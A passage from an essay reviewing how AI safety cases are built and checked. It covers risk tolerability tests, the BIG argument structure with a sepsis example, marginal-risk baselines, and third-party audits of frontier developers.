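The fourth step is an improvement because someone has to take responsibility for the remaining risk. In Britain, the test would be whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This test is hard to apply to extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and no safeguard would be too expensive. They think the practicability test eases the problem, but they don't show how to compare the cost with the benefit.

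Their sketch is also less complete than its top claim suggests. They chose the two hazardous events as examples, so even perfect control of both would not show that the system can't lead to a catastrophe in another way. They set no tolerable level of risk, and much of their evidence comes from published research on other models. Anthropic's argument has faults, but unlike the sketch, it includes an explicit claim that the list of threats is sufficient.

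Advocates can fairly reply that a company has to decide on a particular day whether to release a model. Clymer and colleagues say they deliberately focus on that decision, although their framework could be adapted to decisions about further training. Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability can also be very strong, however carelessly the company trained it. If experts try hard to get a model to help with a weapon and it can't, the history of its training data hardly matters. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear what a frontier safety case should look like.

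That reply gets weaker as models improve. Once a model has the ability, the argument has to rest on safeguards and on how the model tends to behave, which tests measure least reliably. Knowing how the developer trained the model then becomes much more useful. Release is also too late a starting point if staff already use the model to write the company's software. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases and required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. This covers more of a model's life than a single decision at launch, but it still leaves out most of the choices that Feakins and colleagues want developers to justify.

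### Starting from the whole system

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* offers a broader structure. The name stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli is an author of both this paper and the critique, so their agreement is not independent support. The argument has four linked parts:

- An ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and explains the trade-offs to the people affected.
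- A system argument deals with the hazards of the whole product or service, including the people who supervise it.
- A third argument covers any model that developers trained for one purpose, such as detecting pedestrians.
- A fourth covers general-purpose models, using capability tests, audits and attempts to break the safeguards.

Most frontier safety cases contain only the last part. The BIG paper accepts that this work is essential, but says it leaves out more immediate harms that arise when someone builds a general-purpose model into a particular product.

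Their example of integration is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One clinical hazard is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalize this recommendation during training so that the model learns to avoid it. They use the hazard analysis to decide what to penalize, then use evidence about the trained model to judge how much of the clinical risk remains. Risk assessment and assurance inform each other here in the same way as in the ferry example.

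The hospital can do this because it knows the task. It can't establish whether the underlying general-purpose model would also help a stranger make a weapon. The model's developer doesn't know how the hospital's doctors will react to a bad recommendation, so each needs a claim from the other. The BIG structure shows this dependence, but it works only if the developer gives the hospital enough information to rely on, and keeps doing so when it updates the model.

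### Comparing with what people would do otherwise

An absolute error rate cannot be measured when nobody knows what a correct answer would be. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (January 2026) includes a template for evaluating systems in this situation. A developer can base its argument on marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds compared with what people would use without it.

The city might compare the new ferry with the old boat and its captain. If the old boat hit a kayak once every 300 years and the new ferry is likely to hit one once every 500, switching reduces the risk. This comparison is easier to support because some errors in the kayak count affect both figures and cancel out. It still needs evidence about the old boat, which may itself have been too dangerous.

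Choosing a baseline is more awkward for frontier models. A developer could truthfully say that its new model adds only 10% to the risk from models already on the market. If ten developers in a row each added 10%, with the previous models included in the baseline, the total risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level. Marginal risk is a sensible basis for choosing between two options, but somebody also has to track the total risk.

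### Who checks the checkers' work?

Outside assurance of AI systems is new. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues describe a prototype process with a table of who is responsible for what, interviews, a scale for rating how mature the developer's practices are, and a report template modelled on business accounting. They tried it on a tool that tags documents for a large company and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and asked experts to comment. The early results suggest that the process is usable and can find problems specific to a system. However, neither tool resembles a frontier model, and a frontier model's developer may redact the most important evidence.

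Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. If the standards require only that a company have a risk process, an auditor could confirm that it has one without checking whether its bioweapon filters are switched on.
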